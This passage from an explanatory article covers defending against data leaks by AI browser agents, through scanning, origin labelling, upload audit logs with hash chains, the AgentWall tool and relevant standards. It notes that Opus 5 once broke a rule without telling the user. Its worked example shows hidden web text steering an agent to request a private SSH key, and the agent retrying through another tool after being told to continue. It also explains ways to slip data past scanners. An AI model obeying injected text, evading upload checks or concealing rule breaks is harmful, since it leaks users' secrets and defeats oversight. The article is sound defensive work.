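A host can also scan the contents of outgoing files, which companies call data loss prevention. Google Cloud says that Chrome Enterprise, the version of Chrome for businesses, applies it to agents' work. A scanner looks for known patterns, such as the first line of a private key file, the format of a payment card number or the hash of a confidential document. Ana's host can scan the staging copy just before the upload.

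Scanning catches mistakes well. If Ana once copied her key into the outbox and forgot about it, the scanner would probably recognise the key. But an attacker can hide the key's pattern by having the agent encode, compress or encrypt the file, or turn it into a picture. The host can refuse files that it can't open, such as password-protected archives, and accept only the few formats that job applications need. Even then, a PDF can contain encoded text, and a scanner can't try every encoding.

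The host has to run a separate scan on any text the agent types, before the browser receives it. A private key can't be paraphrased, because it is useless if one character is wrong, but the agent could type it in several pieces. Ana's salary could leak without any encoding, because a scanner that searches for "61,000" would miss a sentence saying she earns a little over sixty thousand.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking where data came from rather than what it looks like. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the website's origin. Text the agent produces inherits the labels of the material it used, so a paraphrase keeps the label of the original. When the agent tries to write into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with the page's origin and, if they differ, asks the user whether to proceed.

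In the team's own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced unauthorised transfers to zero. It increased running times by 2.07% to 5.79%, with no statistically significant loss in completed tasks. The reduction depends on users answering the questions correctly, and people approve many requests they should refuse. Labels could also spread until almost everything the agent writes carries several of them, so users would face more questions. A host could extend the idea to local files by labelling text from the outbox and, without asking Ana, blocking it from going anywhere outside the grant.

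### What containment costs

Containment removes much of what makes these products attractive. AI Central's *open sesame* notes that Comet's agent shops, sends email and manages calendars through the user's logged-in accounts, and that Claude in Chrome also works inside services where the user has signed in. A new browser profile isn't signed in to any of these accounts. If Ana wants the agent to answer her email, she has to sign in inside the boundary, and the agent could then leak anything in her mailbox.

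The Washington results show the same trade-off. The three agents that didn't read frames from other origins also couldn't fill in a form, so none of them could have applied for a job on Ana's behalf. Roesner and Kohlbrenner think better designs could offer both, for example by using a separate agent for each origin. For now, they recommend that users avoid agentic browsers.

Lists of permitted servers cause smaller problems. Many websites load scripts, fonts or CAPTCHAs from other companies' servers, and a page may fail until Ana adds those servers to the list. Each server she adds is another place the agent can send data.

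For a single application, Ana only has to copy one file, sign in to one website and perhaps approve a second. Searching for jobs is harder to contain, because the agent has to visit websites that nobody can list in advance. She can split the work into two sessions. In the first, the agent searches the open web without access to her files or accounts, and she picks jobs from the results. In the second, the agent starts without the first session's history and gets cv.pdf and access to the chosen employer's website. A hostile page in the first session can still mislead the agent about a job, but it can't get her CV.

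## What should an audit record of uploads contain?

An audit record of uploads should show which file the agent tried to attach, which website it was for, which rule the host applied, and whether the page could read the file. The host writes a record for every attempt, including those it refuses. Ana or a developer can use these records to detect a leak, to reconstruct how it happened, or to show that the host enforced a rule. Of these uses, only detection can prevent harm, and it often comes too late.

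### What a record can do in time

A record of a completed upload comes too late to protect the file, because the page may already have read it, but the record can still limit the damage. If a user learns within minutes that their private key has leaked, they can revoke its access before a thief logs in. They can't do anything similar for a leaked CV or passport scan.

A refused upload is a more useful warning than a completed one, because the file hasn't gone through the upload tool. An agent that requests the private key has probably read hostile text, and its next attempt may use a route the host doesn't check. The host can prevent that attempt by stopping the task at the first such request, or by alerting Ana so she can stop it.

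Reconstructing an upload after it happens lets Ana work out what to replace and whom to warn. Evidence that the host enforced a rule also comes from past events, but a developer who collects it before each release can find a broken rule before an attacker does.

### The fields

The table shows the host's entries for two requests in the same session. In the first, the agent followed hidden text and asked for the private key. In the second, it attached the CV.

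| Field | Private key | CV |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | 413, 5 October 2026, 14:04:52 | 416, 5 October 2026, 14:05:40 |
| User | ana | ana |
| Agent and session | Agent's name and version, session 88 | The same |
| Task | Request that Ana typed at 14:02 | The same |
| Route | File picker | File picker |
| Requested path | /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519 | /home/ana/outbox/cv.pdf |
| Source of the path | Web content | Ana's request |
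| Canonical path | Not resolved | /home/ana/outbox/cv.pdf |
| Hash and size | Not read | 9c41..., 184,320 bytes |
| Page origin | https://jobs.example | https://jobs.example |
| Frame origin | https://jobs.example | https://jobs.example |
| Rule applied | Outside the approved directory; rule set 31 | Grant 7; rule set 31 |
| Decision | Refuse | Allow |
| Approver | None | Ana, through the grant, 14:02 |
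| Outcome | Nothing given to the browser | In entries 417 and 418 |

The host numbers its entries because a jump in the computer's clock would make the order of events uncertain. It records both origins because they can differ.

A difference between the requested and canonical paths can reveal a symbolic link. The Linux version of `check_path` refuses links without following them, so for those requests the host records the error, such as `ELOOP`, instead of a canonical path. Ana can use the hash of the staging copy to identify which of her two CVs the agent sent.

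The host should record its decision before it gives the browser the file, and refuse the upload if it can't write the entry. Otherwise, a crash could leave an upload with no record. The host should then add a second entry with the result, "attached" or "unknown". If an allowed upload has no second entry, the host stopped before writing it, and Ana should assume the page has the file.

A third entry can record a request that carries data from the browser to the website. Without this entry, the file may still have left the laptop, because a page can send a file later, in small pieces or through a WebSocket. The host can therefore truthfully record "attached, no request seen" but not "selected, never sent".

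### Reconstructing Ana's session

The host's log for the whole task, in shortened form, looks like this:

```
411  14:02:10  task opened     "Apply for the job at jobs.example ..."
412  14:02:10  grant created   cv.pdf to https://jobs.example, 1 upload
413  14:04:52  refused         private key, through the file picker
414  14:05:09  answer          Ana: continue without this file
415  14:05:14  refused         private key, through the drop tool
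416  14:05:40  allowed         cv.pdf, through the file picker
417  14:05:41  attached        result of entry 416
418  14:06:22  request seen    187,000 bytes to https://jobs.example
```

Ana's request didn't mention the key, and entry 413 lists web content as the source of the key's path, so the agent must have read the path on a page between 14:02:10 and 14:04:52. A developer can use the session number to look up which pages the agent had open then and find the hidden text.

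The agent tried again through the drop tool five seconds after Ana told it to continue. This suggests that it was still following the hidden text and that she should have stopped the task. A host could stop the task automatically at the second request for a secret file.

The host refused both requests based on the path alone, so its upload tools never opened the key. The CV's hash matches the one in the grant. The request at 14:06:22 was slightly larger than the CV, which is consistent with a submitted form that included the file, although size alone can't prove what the request contained.

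These entries can't rule out that the agent read the key with a command-line tool and typed it into a form. To rule that out, Ana needs the records of her other tools, or a boundary that kept the key out of the agent's reach. Without either, replacing the key is the safe choice.

If the host had recorded only successful uploads, the log would contain an ordinary job application and no sign of an attack. Records of refusals also help identify rules that are too strict. If the log shows that the host keeps refusing a document Ana wanted to send, she can put it in the outbox before she gets frustrated and switches the limit off.

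### Telling the agent from the user

When Ana and her agent share a browser, it is hard to tell which of them uploaded a file, because the website sees the same browser and signed-in account either way. According to a press release, HackerNoon's *SquareX Shows AI Browsers Fall Prey to OAuth Attacks* (2025), the security company SquareX found no way to separate a user's activity from that of Comet's agent, since both send requests from the same browser.

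SquareX sells a browser extension as the solution, so it has an interest in making the problem sound hopeless. Its point holds for tools that watch only network traffic. But a host carries out the agent's actions itself, so it can mark every file command it sends as the agent's.

Ana's own uploads are harder to record, because the host doesn't detect which file she chose if she takes over the tab and uses the native picker. The host should record when control passes between her and the agent, and mark each upload as "agent", "person" or "unknown". "Unknown" covers agents that operate the whole screen, and sessions in which a browser extension could have typed into the agent's chat. A separate browser profile for the agent removes much of the doubt about who uploaded a file, because Ana has no reason to upload anything from that profile.

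It is less clear what enterprise browser products record. Google Cloud claims that Chrome Enterprise applies data loss prevention to agents' work, which suggests that the browser recognises some of that work, but the claim doesn't show whether an upload record names the agent, the frame's origin or the person who approved the file. A company can find out by having an employee attach a harmless file by hand and an agent attach the same file, then comparing the two records.

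### Protecting the log

The host has to write the log where the agent can't change it. An agent that can run commands under Ana's account could delete the log, so it belongs outside the containment boundary, with the host's checks and Ana's grants. The model's report of what it did can't replace this log, since Opus 5 once broke a rule without telling the user.

The agent shouldn't be able to read the log either, because it lists Ana's files and the websites she uses. The log also contains text that a stranger may have written. For example, a requested path could include a line break followed by a fake log entry, or instructions for a model later asked to summarise the log. The host should encode line breaks, limit the length of each field and label such text as untrusted.

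Chained hashes make later changes visible. The host stores a hash with each entry, calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the host joins the two values before hashing them. Because each hash depends on the one before it, changing an old entry affects every later hash. To check the log, a program recalculates the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

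Suppose someone wants to hide the first request for the key.

| Change to the log | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Edit entry 413 | The stored hash of 413 is wrong |
| Edit entry 413 and recalculate its hash | The stored hash of 414 is wrong |
| Delete entry 413 | The stored hash of 414 is wrong |
| Edit entry 413 and recalculate every hash up to 418 | Nothing |
| Delete the last two entries | Nothing |

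The last two changes succeed because the hash function is public and the chain contains no secret. To catch them, the host can end each task by sending the latest entry number and hash to a place that an intruder on the laptop can't alter, such as Ana's phone. If the phone holds the hash of entry 418, a rewritten log will have a different hash for that entry, and a shortened log won't contain the entry. Entries written after the latest message remain unprotected.

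Chaining can't detect events the host never recorded or entries that were false when written. It also can't recover the original text of an altered entry or identify who changed it.

### AgentWall

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) presents a working program that combines a rule check with a log. The program runs either as an MCP proxy between an agent and its tools or as a plugin for OpenClaw. It checks each action the agent proposes against a written policy, then allows the action, denies it or asks the user.

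Each AgentWall log entry records the time, the agent program, the tool or command, the decision, and whether it came from the policy or a rate limit. AgentWall writes the log independently of the agent's client program. For uploads, a host would need to add at least the frame's origin, the file's hash and the task.

Aravind ran 14 tests of AgentWall 0.8.1 on a Mac, using a script that sent tool calls directly through the proxy. AgentWall made the expected decision in 13. It denied attempts to read an SSH key and a cloud credentials file, and allowed reading and writing inside the workspace. One test sent 35 commands within a minute against a limit of 30. The log recorded 30 allowed calls, then five denials with the rate limit as the reason.

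The one failure involved a command to delete a folder in /tmp. AgentWall should have asked the user, but it denied the command because a rule against deleting "/" matched any path that began with a slash. Prefix matching also caused the upload checks to accept "outbox-old", but AgentWall's mistake was safer because it blocked an action instead of allowing one.

AgentWall recorded all 50 decisions made during the session. A decision took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 at most, far less than a tool usually takes to run, so a rule check need not slow an agent noticeably.

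The evaluation is weaker evidence about security because Aravind chose the tests, no model took part, none of the tests involved a browser upload, and nobody attacked the log. The paper calls the log "tamper-evident" but describes no hash chain or other mechanism that would reveal a change. It also acknowledges that protection weakens if important actions can bypass the proxy.

### Standards and legal duties

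No standard or law covered here requires Ana's host to keep an upload log. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the records programs keep of their own operation, comes closest to a shared vocabulary for one. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a record for each tool call, with the tool's name and type, an identifier for the call, and the kind of error if it failed. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name and version and an identifier for the conversation.

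A program that follows these conventions does not record a tool's arguments or results unless its operator opts in. By default, the record of Ana's session would show that the agent called an upload tool but not which file it requested. The conventions also have no field for the person who authorised the agent or the limits she set. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* criticises this gap from an auditor's point of view.

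A developer can add the missing fields, but the vocabulary is likely to change. OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository still marked them as in development on 21 August and had no official release.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for public comment until 2 April. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how a log could tie each action to a human authorisation. They also proposed tracking where prompts and input data came from, as the "source of the path" field does for uploads.

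The draft sets no requirements. It covers agents inside companies and leaves those of private individuals for possible later work. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST separately requested information on securing agents, and *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts over 80 substantive comments on that request.

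The European Union's AI Act requires event logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products.

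An agent that fills in Ana's job applications probably isn't a high-risk system, though software that employers use to filter applications can be. Article 12 doesn't mention uploads, and it lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

The law firm Taylor Wessing advises that providers of high-risk systems must keep their logs for at least six months. Its summary cites Article 12, but that article contains no such period, so the figure presumably comes from elsewhere in the Act.

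*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. For the same reason, an approver field that reads "Approved by Ana" is of little use unless the host also keeps the path, origin and preview Ana saw when she pressed "Send once".

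### Decoys, release tests and rule reviews

An empty log can mean either that no agent attempted an upload or that the host stopped recording. *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) gives the same warning about monitoring screens. The host can write an entry at the start and end of every session, but regular tests are better evidence that both the checks and the log work.

A decoy is a file that looks valuable but has no real use. Ana could put a fake key containing a unique marker in her .ssh folder. A request for the key is a sign of hostile text or an agent that has strayed from its task. If the marker appears in outgoing traffic, the agent has found a way around the upload check. Ana can also plant a password for an otherwise unused online account that alerts her to login attempts, which can reveal a leak that the host never recorded.

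Decoys don't catch an attacker who takes only the real key, and a search for the marker fails if the agent encodes the file. Backup programs and virus scanners read every file on a disk, so an alarm on each read would go off constantly. The alarm works better if it is limited to upload requests, outgoing data and login attempts.

Before each release, a developer can run a script that requests forbidden paths through every upload tool, including the path cases from the section on approved directories. The script should call the tools directly, as Aravind's did, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the model resists. Each request passes only if all of the following hold:

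- the decision matches the expected one
- the log contains one decision entry for the request, and that entry names the right rule
- the test website has received no forbidden file.

The script also needs at least one upload that should succeed, because a host that refuses every upload would pass all the other tests. The developer should run the script again after updates to the browser or the automation library, since either can change how files reach a page.

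The host should record changes to its rules in the same log, with the old value, the new value and who made the change. Each upload entry already names the rule set in force. A reviewer can then look for changes that widened access, especially just before an upload. OpenClaw's function that added requested folders to its own approved list would have been easy to spot, because each new folder would have appeared in the log right before the upload of a file from it.

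The log should also include start-up settings. Playwright's option for unrestricted file access takes effect when the server starts, so a log of only later changes would not show it.

### The privacy cost

A log that protects Ana's files also contains private information about her. The entries from one afternoon show where she applied for jobs. If the laptop belongs to her current employer and the host copies its log to a central server, her manager may learn that she is looking for a job before she has told anyone. File names can also reveal an illness or a court case.

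OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and outputs by default for similar reasons, and also because of their size and the rules on personal data. If an operator needs them in a live system, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the main record, so that different people can have access to each.

An upload log can work the same way. The host can store a hash instead of each file, because the hash is enough to identify a version Ana still has. It can keep full paths on her laptop and send a central server only the decision, the rule and the file type. The web page that misled the agent is worth keeping for an investigation, but it may contain other people's data, so the host should store it apart from the log and delete it sooner.

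A hash also reveals information about a file, because anyone with a copy of a document can hash it and check whether Ana sent that version. If a file contains only a four-digit PIN, an attacker needs at most 10,000 guesses to recover it from the hash. The host can prevent both by mixing a secret value into every hash, but a company would then need the secret to compare the hashes with its own list of confidential documents.

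Deleting old entries would normally break the chain. To avoid this, the host can keep each entry's private details in a separate file with a random value, and include only a hash of the two in the chain. After Ana deletes the details and the random value, no one can use the remaining hash to guess the details, and the rest of the log still passes the check. She can keep file names for a few weeks and the record of decisions for much longer.
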